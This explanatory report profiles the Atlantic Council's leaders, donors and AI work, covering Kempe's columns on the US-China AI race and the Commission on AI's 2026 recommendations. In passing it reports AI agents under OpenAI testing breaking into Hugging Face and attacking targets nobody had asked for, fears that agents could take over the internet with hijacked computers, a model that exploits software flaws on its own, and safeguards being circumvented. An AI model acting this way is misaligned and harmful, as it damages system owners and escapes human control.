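# The leaders of the Atlantic Council and its technology centers: their work and views on AI

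## Who leads the Atlantic Council and its AI and technology centers?

The Atlantic Council is an American think tank based in Washington, DC. It works on international affairs and favors close ties between the United States and its allies, especially in Europe. In *The Atlantic Council at 65, the US at 250*, board chair John F.W. Rogers and president Frederick Kempe (2026) trace the Council to the Berlin crisis of 1961. On July 24 of that year, Secretary of State Dean Rusk met statesmen from several groups that promoted transatlantic ties and urged them to create a single independent voice for the alliance. The Council was formed by the end of the year.

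The Atlantic Council now has sixteen programs and centers, which cover most regions of the world and subjects from energy to finance. Its work on artificial intelligence comes mainly from the Atlantic Council Technology Programs, a division led by Graham Brookie, and from the Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, which is led by Matthew Kroenig and deals with defense and grand strategy. That work often discusses frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, and export controls, which are government limits on selling goods abroad. In this field, those limits apply mainly to sales of advanced AI chips to China.

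### The chair, the president and the International Advisory Board

The board of directors is legally responsible for the Council, as the board of any American nonprofit is, and its chair is unpaid. The president and chief executive is a full-time employee who runs the staff. The International Advisory Board consists of heads of global companies and former government leaders of cabinet rank or above, who meet senior officials, contribute to the Council's work and advise its leadership.

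Kempe has been president since 2007, and the Atlantic Council's *2026 Global Leadership Forum Distilled*, a web page dated November 12, 2026, still lists him as president and chief executive. According to the World Economic Forum's short biography *Frederick Kempe*, he previously spent more than 25 years at the Wall Street Journal, where he was a columnist, assistant managing editor for international news, and the longest-serving editor of its European edition. He still writes a weekly column for the Council.

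Rogers still chaired the Council in April 2026, when he and Kempe signed its annual letter. He served in the Reagan White House, at the Treasury and at the State Department before joining the bank Goldman Sachs in 1994, where he became chief of staff to successive chief executives.

General James L. Jones, an earlier chairman, left in February 2009 to become President Obama's national security adviser. Senator Chuck Hagel succeeded him and left in 2013 to become secretary of defense. Brent Scowcroft, the retired general after whom the Council named its defense center, filled in until January 2014, when Jon Huntsman Jr., a former governor of Utah and ambassador to China, took over. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Atlantic Council Of The U S Inc*, Huntsman left on October 31, 2017, Jones came back as interim chair, and Rogers was chairman by 2019.

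A second Goldman Sachs executive took a senior role in 2026. On March 16 the Atlantic Council (2026) announced that John E. Waldron, the bank's president and chief operating officer, would succeed Stephen Hadley as chairman of the International Advisory Board. Scowcroft and Kempe founded the board in 2007, and its three previous chairs were Scowcroft, Hadley and David McCormick, who is now a Republican senator from Pennsylvania. Waldron also sits on the board of the US-China Business Council and on an advisory council to China's securities regulator. These roles are relevant because the Atlantic Council writes so much about competition with China.

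Hadley, who was national security adviser to George W. Bush, remains one of two executive vice chairs of the main board and chairs its Strategy and Programs Committee.

### The heads of the centers

The Technology Programs have five units. The GeoTech Center studies technology and geopolitics. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, or DFRLab, uses public sources to investigate disinformation and other online activity. The Cyber Statecraft Initiative works on cybersecurity and geopolitics. The Democracy + Tech Initiative works on how societies design, fund and govern digital technology, and the Capacity Building Initiative works on training. In its review of 2025, the Atlantic Council (2026) counts 55 training sessions around the world for more than 1,200 people, and six student competitions in cyber policy.

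Two people oversee all five units. DFRLab's *Graham Brookie*, his official biography, lists Brookie as the Council's vice president for technology programs and strategy and as senior director of DFRLab. DFRLab's *Tess deBlanc-Knowles* lists deBlanc-Knowles as senior director of the Technology Programs, with the same five units under her. Neither biography specifies who reports to whom. Brookie is probably more senior, since he is a vice president and coordinates technology work across the whole Council, while deBlanc-Knowles oversees only the Technology Programs.

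Brookie worked at the White House and the National Security Council under Obama, first for the president's top aide on homeland security and counterterrorism and later on communications strategy. DeBlanc-Knowles, by contrast, has spent much of her career on AI policy. She was director for research and analysis at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that Congress created in 2018. She then worked at the White House science office, where she led the 2023 update of the government's AI research plan and co-chaired the task force on a National AI Research Resource, a proposed pool of computing power and data for researchers. Before joining the Council, she advised the National Science Foundation on its AI investments.

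It is less clear who runs the GeoTech Center and the Cyber Statecraft Initiative under them, because neither biography names a separate head for either one. GeoTech began in 2020 under David Bray, and in June 2022 the Atlantic Council (2022) appointed Lloyd Whitman, a physicist from the White House science office, as its next senior director. The latest tax filing that lists Whitman covers 2023.

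In July 2019, the Atlantic Council hired Trey Herr from Microsoft to direct its Cyber Statecraft Initiative, which was then part of the Scowcroft Center (Atlantic Council, 2019). Many online biographies still list him as director, but his current Atlantic Council profile, *Trey Herr*, describes him as a former senior director who is now a nonresident senior fellow, an outside affiliate of the initiative.

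Barry Pavel was director of the Scowcroft Center when Herr arrived, and the tax filings list him as a senior vice president through 2021. They list Kroenig as head of the center from 2023, and the Atlantic Council (2026) gave him the same title in February 2026. Kroenig and Brookie each earned $320,308 in salary in 2024, which suggests the Council treats the defense and technology posts as equals.

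| Center | Head | Dates | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoTech Center | David Bray | From 2020 | Founding head |
| GeoTech Center | Lloyd Whitman | From June 2022; on the 2023 tax filing | White House science office under Obama and Trump; National Science Foundation |
| GeoTech Center | No separate head in the overseers' biographies | 2026 | Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles oversee the center |
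| Cyber Statecraft Initiative | Trey Herr | From July 2019; no longer in post | Microsoft; Harvard's Belfer cybersecurity project |
| Cyber Statecraft Initiative | No separate head in the overseers' biographies | 2026 | Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles oversee the initiative |
| DFRLab | Graham Brookie | At the Council since 2017; in post in late 2026 | White House; National Security Council |
| Scowcroft Center | Barry Pavel | In post in July 2019; on the 2021 tax filing | At the Council since at least 2014 |
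| Scowcroft Center | Matthew Kroenig | By 2023; in post in February 2026 | Ran the center's strategy initiative |

### Income and donors

Almost all of the Council's revenue comes from gifts and grants. ProPublica puts that revenue at $69.9 million in 2024, up from $63.6 million in 2023 and $22.1 million in 2014. Despite this growth, the Council ran deficits of $7.3 million in 2022 and $7.7 million in 2023, followed by a surplus of $1.5 million in 2024. The auditors for 2024 found a material weakness in its internal controls, a flaw that could make its financial tracking and reporting less reliable.

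Each year the Council publishes a list of its donors grouped by gift size, without the exact amount or purpose of each gift. The table lists the main government, defense and technology donors from the Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026).

| Gift in 2025 | Governments | Defense contractors | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million or more | United Arab Emirates embassy; US Department of Defense; US Department of State | MITRE | None |
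| $500,000–$999,999 | United Kingdom; Norwegian foreign ministry | Saab | Amazon Web Services |
| $250,000–$499,999 | Sweden; Taiwan's representative office; Norwegian defense ministry; US Department of Energy | Northrop Grumman; General Atomics; Airbus | Google |
| $100,000–$249,999 | Canada; Denmark; Spain; Lithuanian defense ministry | Lockheed Martin; RTX; Booz Allen Hamilton | Microsoft; Meta; Qualcomm |
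| $50,000–$99,999 | Saudi Arabia; Kuwait; US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Thales; Leonardo DRS | Nvidia; Palantir |

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear by name on the donor list. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is listed at $1 million or more. It funds a good deal of research on AI safety. Meta's giving has dropped sharply, from the top band in the Atlantic Council's *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024) to less than $250,000 two years later.

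Some of the largest donors also help govern the Council. The top donor band for 2025 lists Rogers jointly with Goldman Sachs. It also lists Adrienne Arsht, who, like Hadley, is an executive vice chair. Technology companies are also involved in the Council through its Commission on AI, a panel of executives and experts that reported in June 2026.

### Do donors shape the work?

The most detailed criticism comes from the Quincy Institute, a rival Washington think tank that considers American foreign policy overly militarized. Its *Big Ideas and Big Money* tracked funding for 50 leading US think tanks from 2019 to 2023. The Atlantic Council received the most from foreign governments, $20.8 million, and the most from Pentagon contractors, $10.2 million. Those sums equal about 8 and 4 percent of the revenue in its tax filings for the five years. They are minimums, because Quincy used the bottom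 of each donation range. Quincy also counted state-owned companies, NATO and the United Nations as foreign governments.

The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) again ranks the Council first, with $2.53 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024. Both rankings include only think tanks that disclose their donors, which is partly why the Council comes first. About 40 percent of the think tanks in the 2026 update disclose none.

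It is harder to show that the money changes what the Council publishes. According to the 2026 press release, the money might explain why so many think tanks supported the American attack on Iran that February, but the longer study states that its data do not imply causation. The study describes one case at the Council, based on leaked emails that The Intercept reported. While Pavel ran the Scowcroft Center, the Council let the UAE's ambassador comment on a draft report about US policy toward Iran. Pavel said that the center collected opinions from the governments and companies that supported it and passed these on to authors. The report's author accepted some of the ambassador's smaller changes but kept her main argument.

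The New York Times reported in 2014 that Bahaa Hariri, the Lebanese billionaire who paid for the Atlantic Council's Middle East center, had complained after its founding head, Michele Dunne, called the removal of Egypt's president a military coup and urged Washington to suspend military aid. Dunne left four months later, though the timing does not prove that the complaint was the cause. Hariri was still a donor in 2025, giving at least $500,000.

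The Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy* requires every donor to agree that the Council keeps control of the content and conclusions of any work the donor pays for. The Council takes no positions as an organization, and its publications represent only their authors' views, so it has no institutional view on AI. Under its gift rules, it puts the independence condition in writing for any contribution of $250 or more. It reviews money from foreign governments under a process that a board committee approved, partly to comply with the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who lobby for foreign governments to register. The Council defends taking this money, arguing that a broad mix of donors protects its credibility and that these governments are allies and partners of the United States.

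The Atlantic Council's record on donor disclosure is mixed. Its policy is generally to refuse anonymous gifts, with exceptions for individuals. Its 2025 donor list includes five anonymous donors who each gave $250,000 or more, for a total of at least $1.75 million. The Quincy Institute scores think tanks out of five for transparency, and by its criteria this list would earn three. The Council publishes the list, updates it yearly and sorts donors into many funding bands, but it would lose points for including anonymous donors and omitting exact amounts.

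Another limit of the policy is that it protects a report's text only after someone has decided to write it. Much of Quincy's concern is with what happens earlier, when a think tank chooses its subjects and staff, and when researchers avoid conclusions that might lose them the next grant. Quincy draws on interviews that the scholars Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas held with dozens of think tank employees and grant managers. Some of them described this kind of self-censorship, which no contract with a donor can rule out.

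At least one Council leader has written against a donor's interests on AI. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gave the Council between $50,000 and $99,999 in 2025. That December, deBlanc-Knowles argued in an article listed with her DFRLab biography that selling high-end chips to Chinese companies could erode the American lead in computing power. But Nvidia's gift was under 0.2 percent of the Council's yearly income, so the article is weak evidence of how its staff would treat a donor as large as the UAE or the Pentagon.

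## What does Frederick Kempe say about China and the dangers of AI?

Frederick Kempe writes about AI in his weekly column, Inflection Points. He thinks the United States and China are in a contest over AI and that the United States has to lead it. In 2026 he began writing more about the dangers of AI itself, and that September he called on Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to rethink how their countries compete.

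### Kempe's columns from November 2025 to June 2026

In *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, published by the Atlantic Council on November 11, 2025, Kempe wrote that the world had entered "the most consequential tech race since the dawn of the nuclear age". He expects the outcome to determine whose values set global norms on subjects from online commerce to autonomous weapons. He cites the internet as a precedent, because its basic protocols favored openness and free speech and so influenced how two generations lived online. If the United States and its allies lose the race, he fears that AI will become more a tool of political control than of individual freedom.

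Kempe thinks it is misleading to compare the AI race with the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb, as some people do. He agrees that both could do great good and catastrophic harm, and that both depend partly on scientific breakthroughs. But the Manhattan Project was a secret, centralized government effort to build one weapon during a war, whereas private companies have brought AI to its present abilities, and it affects how whole societies work and make decisions. He therefore expects the race to depend on many things, including chips, energy, skilled workers and how widely people use AI.

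Because companies matter so much, Kempe worries that China can direct its companies toward national goals while Washington cannot. He quotes Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, who had just told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race. Huang was not a neutral judge, since Trump had announced a week earlier that he would keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.

In an Atlantic Council column published on April 30, 2026, when the United States was at war with Iran, Kempe described Mythos, rather than Iran, as the most consequential geopolitical warning of the moment. Mythos is an AI model from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to reports Kempe cites, it can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and there are thousands of these flaws in the systems behind finance, communications and critical infrastructure. The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows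 push for guardrails at Xi Trump talks* explains that Anthropic withheld Mythos from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it.

Kempe ranks Mythos above a war because, in his view, governments understand wars. They can work out what deters an enemy and try to limit escalation. They have no such experience with AI, and he thinks elected leaders do not understand the systems they are supposed to regulate. He fears the advantage in cyberspace and on the battlefield will go to whoever uses AI first. He reports that central bankers and finance officials visiting the Council that month raised Mythos in private as often as slow growth or debt. He also says a senior American official told him OpenAI and Google were close behind. Readers cannot check either claim, because both come from private conversations.

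The April column lists four "generational risks":

- people using AI to make biological weapons
- synthetic media making it harder to know what is true
- a few countries or companies gaining too much power
- workers losing jobs faster than societies can adapt

Kempe leaves out the danger that AI systems might escape their developers' control, which became the center of the debate that September.

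He then asks whether the United States and its partners should treat AI as "a competitive race to be won at any cost" or as something that needs new rules, new forms of international cooperation and perhaps new institutions. He doesn't answer directly but clearly leans toward new rules. He writes that after the Industrial Revolution, it took decades and two world wars before the United States and its allies founded the United Nations, NATO and the postwar financial institutions. He doubts there will be that much time to respond to AI.

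On June 1, 2026, the Atlantic Council published Kempe's column on the report of its Commission on AI, of which he was a member. He was most struck by how little Americans trust AI. He cites polling in which 60 percent distrusted it somewhat or fully, graduates who booed speakers for mentioning it, and a protest by thousands in Utah against a 40,000-acre data center. Kempe thinks this distrust puts the United States at a disadvantage to China, where the public is more optimistic about AI. The commission recommends that government favor uses that help people directly, such as better public services and medical research. That might make AI more popular, but it would not reduce the risks Kempe had listed in April, and some of the distrust is about those risks.

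In the same column he argued that the most important debate was about whether the United States and its partners could guide AI's advance, which he called inevitable. The debate was "no longer whether or how fast the technology will advance", he wrote. Less than four months later, the heads of the leading AI companies were arguing publicly about how fast AI should advance.

### The AI slowdown proposed in September 2026

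The argument had been building inside the companies since July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They wanted the government involved because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals, as Fortune (2026) explained.

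In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI systems with human intentions, publicly agreed with him. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

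On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for a slowdown and gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The Hugging Face attack also worried him because the agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

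Amodei did not propose a halt. Companies would go on training models but take longer to make them safe. His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
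3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) report that Amodei thought the easiest agreement with China would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought joint rules on testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

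*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were among those who agreed. Competition with China remained part of Anthropic's position, however. Its policy chief asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Critics suspected commercial motives, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

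The Atlantic Council published three articles on September 14, ten days before Xi arrived at the White House. Kempe's column, *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026), calls on the two presidents to put the threat of frontier AI at the top of their agenda. In *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), the Council's experts assess the companies' commitments, the state of the technology and the risk to the human race. The third article, *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), adds in the rest of its title that readers should not count them out either.

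Other observers also expected modest results. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues predicted little agreement in *AI Safety* (2026), written for another Washington think tank. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026), Campbell thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. After the meeting, Axios reported that the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The presidents announced no limit on the pace of AI.

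The companies' own slowdown has also been small so far. In November, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future AI more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers this far too little.

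### Did Kempe's position change?

Kempe mostly changed his emphasis. In November 2025 he wrote "And run the United States must", and in June 2026 he still described a "generational struggle" with authoritarian states such as China and Russia. He had already mentioned catastrophic harm in the November column, but he gave the dangers only a few words there. By April they took up much of his column.

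In April, Kempe addressed his question about new rules to the United States and its partners. In his September column, he wanted the American and Chinese presidents to take up the threat together, which makes China part of the solution as well as a rival. Yet the column's title still describes AI as a race and raises the question of how to run it.

### How well does his argument hold up?

Kempe argues that the United States must make a deliberate national effort to lead in AI, because leadership determines whose values prevail and because China can direct its companies while Washington cannot.

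The claim about values depends on one country winning the AI race, and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official now at Stanford, doubts that either will. His Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve true dominance and criticizes the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. An advantage in chips, for example, does not automatically bring an advantage in robots, so each country could lead in different areas. Kempe partly agrees, writing in April that American companies might be ahead in language models while China was moving ahead in applying AI to robotics and manufacturing. If that continues, it seems unlikely that either country's values would win outright.

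His comparison with the internet has a similar weakness. The internet's open design did not stop China from building a heavily censored version, so early technical leadership spread American values only where governments allowed it. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes China as more aggressive than the United States in adopting AI laws, including requirements for public chatbots. A country can therefore influence norms through regulation as well as through better models.

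Kempe also believes that decisions made in the next few months and years will settle whose values shape AI. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions a similar assumption in an Anthropic paper, pointing out that Amodei once expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and that the company had since moved its date to 2028. This is a fair warning about deadlines, but it is weaker now than when ChinAI made it, because AI progress sped up sharply in the summer of 2026.

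Events in 2026 gave mixed support to Kempe's claim about control of companies. Early that year the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow the use of Claude for any lawful military purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Hudson Institute. The case supports Kempe because it is hard to imagine a Chinese company openly refusing its own military.

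In June, however, the White House used export controls to shut down two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #173*, the administration said that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. A Brookings commentary argued that the embargo damaged the administration's own hopes of exporting American AI. Beijing used similar power when it blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI tool. Kempe's premise holds only in the narrower sense that both governments can stop a company from doing something. Washington has not shown that it can make an unwilling company work toward a national goal.

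Even then, the premise does not show that China's system works better. Kempe himself thinks that the "messiness of the free market" could be an American strength, because it directs money and talent to new technologies.

Kempe's conclusion is more convincing if the United States can lead without going as fast as possible. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Alvin Graylin, a former executive at the electronics company HTC, calls the idea that China will win if the United States slows down "complete BS". He may be too confident, since Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judge in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country is ready to slow down. Amodei's position is easier to defend. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer.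 If he is right, the United States could slow down somewhat and still keep the lead that Kempe wants.

### Is "AI race" the right description?

Other critics think that describing AI development as a race is itself harmful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that this description misrepresents what China is trying to do with AI. According to Transformer, it has also distorted the debate over AI rules in both the United States and China and made cooperation harder. Some people who promote the idea of a race sincerely believe in it, but others want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that adding the word "China" to a proposal gets it done.

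Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, argue that the focus on who is winning keeps people from asking basic questions. They compare the alarm over DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language model surprised Washington in January 2025, with the alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames Washington think tanks in particular, calling them uncritical supporters of American policies against China's AI industry.

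Kempe is open to some of this criticism. He writes about winning, and he sat on the Commission on AI with executives whose companies would benefit from a national effort to win. He also reports in the November column that deBlanc-Knowles of the Technology Programs told him China prioritizes applying AI across its economy. If so, the two countries may be pursuing partly different goals.

Still, his columns contain a good answer. In November he wrote that the race "doesn’t boil down to one single measure or factor", and by April he was questioning whether anyone should try to win regardless of the consequences. The competition is also not only an American idea, since China's own AI plan calls the technology "a new focus of international competition", as Perry World House notes.

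Competition also need not rule out cooperation. In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026), Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, makes this case more fully than Kempe does. She wants the United States to have better technology than China and to work with China on the risks. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that talks with China on these risks require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. This matters to Kempe's proposal because he does not trust Beijing.

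Staying ahead of China in AI can conflict with being careful about its dangers. For example, a safety test that delays an American model by six months might be worthwhile even if it gives Chinese companies time to catch up. Kempe does not say in his columns of November, April and June how much of the American lead he would give up for safety.

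## What have the GeoTech Center and its commissions proposed on AI?

The GeoTech Center has made its main proposals on AI through two commissions of business leaders and policymakers. The first GeoTech Commission dealt with technology in general. The second, the Commission on AI, reported in June 2026 on how the United States can stay ahead in AI. It wants federal standards for AI, more public research money, easier visas for AI specialists and closer cooperation with allies. It says much less about how strict the standards should be or who would enforce them.

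### From "technology for good" to American leadership

The Atlantic Council set up the first GeoTech Commission in 2020, the year the center opened under David Bray. The commission aimed to promote "technology for good", and AI was only one of its subjects. The Atlantic Council (2025) described its priorities as American technology leadership, resilient supply chains and global health security. In its May 2021 recommendations on AI, the commission wanted community colleges and vocational programs, as well as universities, to train workers.

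Lloyd Whitman inherited more than ten programs when he took over the center in June 2022. One of them, AI Connect, a partnership with the State Department, taught policymakers around the world about AI, according to the Atlantic Council.

Under Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles, the center has focused more on AI and competition. The first commission also sought to advance American leadership, but the second made it the whole purpose. When the Council launched the Commission on AI in November 2025, Kempe said it would produce strategies to "secure US leadership". Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles edited its report with Raul Brens. The program for the launch event, in the Atlantic Council's *How the US and allies can win the AI era* (2026), lists Brens as director of the GeoTech Center, so the center has its own head under Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles.

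### Who sat on the Commission on AI?

Ron Ash and Kemba Walden were the co-chairs, and Brookie was executive director. Ash runs Accenture Federal Services, which sells technology services to government agencies. John Goodman, a former head of the company, co-chaired the first commission and was a member of the second. Walden is president of the Paladin Global Institute and sits on the Council's board. The honorary co-chairs were Senators Todd Young (Republican) and John Hickenlooper (Democrat) and Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Suzan DelBene (Democrat).

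The members included executives from six companies that are central to the AI industry:

| Company | Member | Job in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Ned Finkle | Vice president of external affairs |
| Google | Markham Erickson | Vice president for government affairs and public policy |
| Microsoft | Amanda Craig Deckard | General manager, Office of Responsible AI |
| Meta | Molly Montgomery | Director of public policy |
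| Amazon Web Services | Dave Levy | Vice president for worldwide public sector |
| Anthropic | Sarah Heck | Head of external affairs |

Besides Brookie and the co-chairs, the commission had 18 members, 13 of whom worked for companies that make or sell technology. The other five were Kempe, Goodman, a lawyer, a consultant and the head of the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet. Kempe wrote in his Atlantic Council column that the members' companies were worth nearly $18 trillion, about a quarter of the US stock market. No member came from OpenAI. There were also no members from universities or labor unions, even though the commission made many recommendations about education and jobs.

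### What the commission recommends

The commission's report, the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), covers six domains: innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy, and allies. The commission chose them because they depend on one another, while different agencies and industries usually manage them separately. It also reached seven findings that apply to all six:

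- The United States cannot compete well in AI unless Americans trust it.
- Using AI widely is as important as inventing it.
- New models have changed cybersecurity, and government and companies need to prepare together.
- AI depends on power, chips, skilled workers and much else, and a weakness in one area holds back the others.
- Allies add to American strength.
- The country needs an AI strategy that outlasts any one administration.
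- It needs a consistent way to measure its progress.

The emphasis on using AI is the most distinctive of these proposals. The commission thinks the United States has concentrated too much on building the next model, while China wants AI to reach 70 percent of its economy by 2027. AI has spread unevenly in the United States, with adoption at 38 percent in the information sector but only 13 percent in manufacturing and 8 percent in transportation, according to US Census data. These survey figures are not directly comparable with the Chinese target.

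The commission wants Washington to double its spending on nonmilitary AI research every year until it reaches $32 billion. Federal spending on AI research has leveled off at about $3.3 billion a year. The commission also wants more money for the National AI Research Resource. A task force recommended $2.6 billion for it over six years, but it has received about $30 million a year, roughly 7 percent of the recommended yearly average. The $32 billion target comes from the National Security Commission on AI. DeBlanc-Knowles, who co-wrote this chapter, had worked on both that commission and the task force.

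On talent, the commission criticizes the Trump administration's $100,000 fee, introduced in September 2025, for new H-1B visas, the main visas for skilled workers. It recommends a more reasonable fee, more visas and a selection process that favors AI skills. Foreign graduates in science and technology can now work in the United States for up to three years before they need an H-1B, and the commission would extend that period for people with doctorates in AI-related fields. It would also create a new visa for AI specialists, with a direct path to permanent residency. As evidence, it notes that 60 percent of the American start-ups on Forbes' 2025 list of leading AI companies have foreign-born founders. This shows how much the industry owes to immigration, but the figure doesn't measure how many founders came on the visas that the commission wants to change.

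The commission wants the United States and its allies to build an "allied AI stack", meaning all the layers that AI needs, from chips and data centers to models and applications. The Trump administration mainly wants other countries to buy an American stack. The commission expects allies to resist that, because they fear that Washington could cut them off in a dispute. It proposes that allies supply some of the layers, especially where the United States is weak, as in chip manufacturing and open models. It also wants AI attachés at important embassies and safety standards written jointly with allies. That same month, the White House used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, which made the fear of a cutoff harder to dismiss.

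The commission is particularly worried about open models, which anyone can download and run. It reports that Chinese open models grew from 1.2 percent of global AI use at the end of 2024 to 30 percent over the course of 2025. But these figures come only from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, so they leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini directly and cannot measure global use. The growth is more certain than its size, because Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, and Airbnb, Pinterest and Notion have built them into their products.

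The commission wants government and industry to give universities and nonprofits the computing power to build American alternatives. Ivan Ferrari made a related argument in July in the Atlantic Council's *GeoTech Cues & Analyses*. He pointed out that Western controls on data centers do not apply to a model running on a laptop, and concluded that the West has to compete by offering its own open models.

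### The national AI scorecard

The commission wants a national scorecard to track American progress on AI. It says the existing numbers are scattered across agencies, surveys and universities, and that too many measure how models do on tests instead of how well they work for people. The scorecard would also separate early warning signs, such as a shortage of teachers with AI training, from later results, such as higher productivity.

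One of the scorecard's energy indicators, for example, is total power capacity, which would show whether the country can power the data centers that companies are planning. The commission reports that planned American computing capacity for 2030 is thirty times the level of mid-2025, so a country with little spare power would soon run short.

Another indicator is where that capacity is located. Virginia, the world's largest data center market, accounted for 15 percent of national growth in commercial electricity demand from 2021 to 2025. Heavy concentration of data centers strains the local grid and leaves AI services more exposed to a local power failure.

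The scorecard would also track how fast the country builds. In 2025 the United States added 55 gigawatts of generating capacity and China added 543. The commission concludes that on electricity the United States is "not even competing" with China. The gap is real, but capacity is the most a plant can produce, and solar and wind farms usually produce much less. The commission's comparison of new transmission lines is weaker because it counts Chinese lines above 220 kilovolts (about 25,000 miles in 2023) but only American lines above 345 kilovolts (888 miles in 2024), which makes the gap look larger than it is. To be useful, the scorecard would have to count the same things in both countries.

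The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published its own method, the *AI Competitiveness Framework*, in May 2026, a month before the commission reported. Analysts using it choose the outcomes that matter to them before they pick indicators. This order makes sense because the same number can be good or bad news depending on the outcome wanted. A boom in data centers looks like success to someone who wants the most computing power, but less so to someone who wants cheap household electricity. The commission also leaves open which agency would run its scorecard.

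### How far do the safety proposals go?

In its chapter on governance, the commission calls for "mandatory and voluntary standards" on risk tiers, government purchasing, data, transparency and incident reporting. It wants these because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so agencies follow federal guidance unevenly and states write their own rules. It also warns that a badly designed federal law could override state protections for civil rights and public safety.

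The commission does not specify which standards would be mandatory, set a threshold for the highest risk tier, name an agency to enforce the standards or propose a penalty for breaking them. It also does not explain which incidents a company would have to report, or how quickly. It is more specific on cybersecurity, where it proposes a center for companies and government to share information about threats. It also wants a successor to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks until the government dissolved it.

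The commission calls its recommendations "directional rather than prescriptive", but it is quite precise on subjects other than standards. It would have the Labor Department report quarterly on the jobs AI creates and destroys, and have the White House budget office require AI training for contracting officials. The vagueness about standards may therefore reflect a lack of agreement, because thirteen companies can more easily agree that risk tiers are a good idea than decide which of their own products belong in the top tier.

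The commission says even less about AI escaping human control. In the chapter on allies, Mark Scott and Ryan Pan write that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could undermine human control more than earlier models did, but they do not discuss this further. Elsewhere the commission treats safety mainly as something AI needs in order to be trusted and adopted. It warns that a serious failure could set the industry back by years, and it includes "existential risks" in a list of public fears that make it harder for the country to compete. It recommends more research on how to test AI, which would help with almost any danger, but it does not address when a company should delay a model or stop training one.

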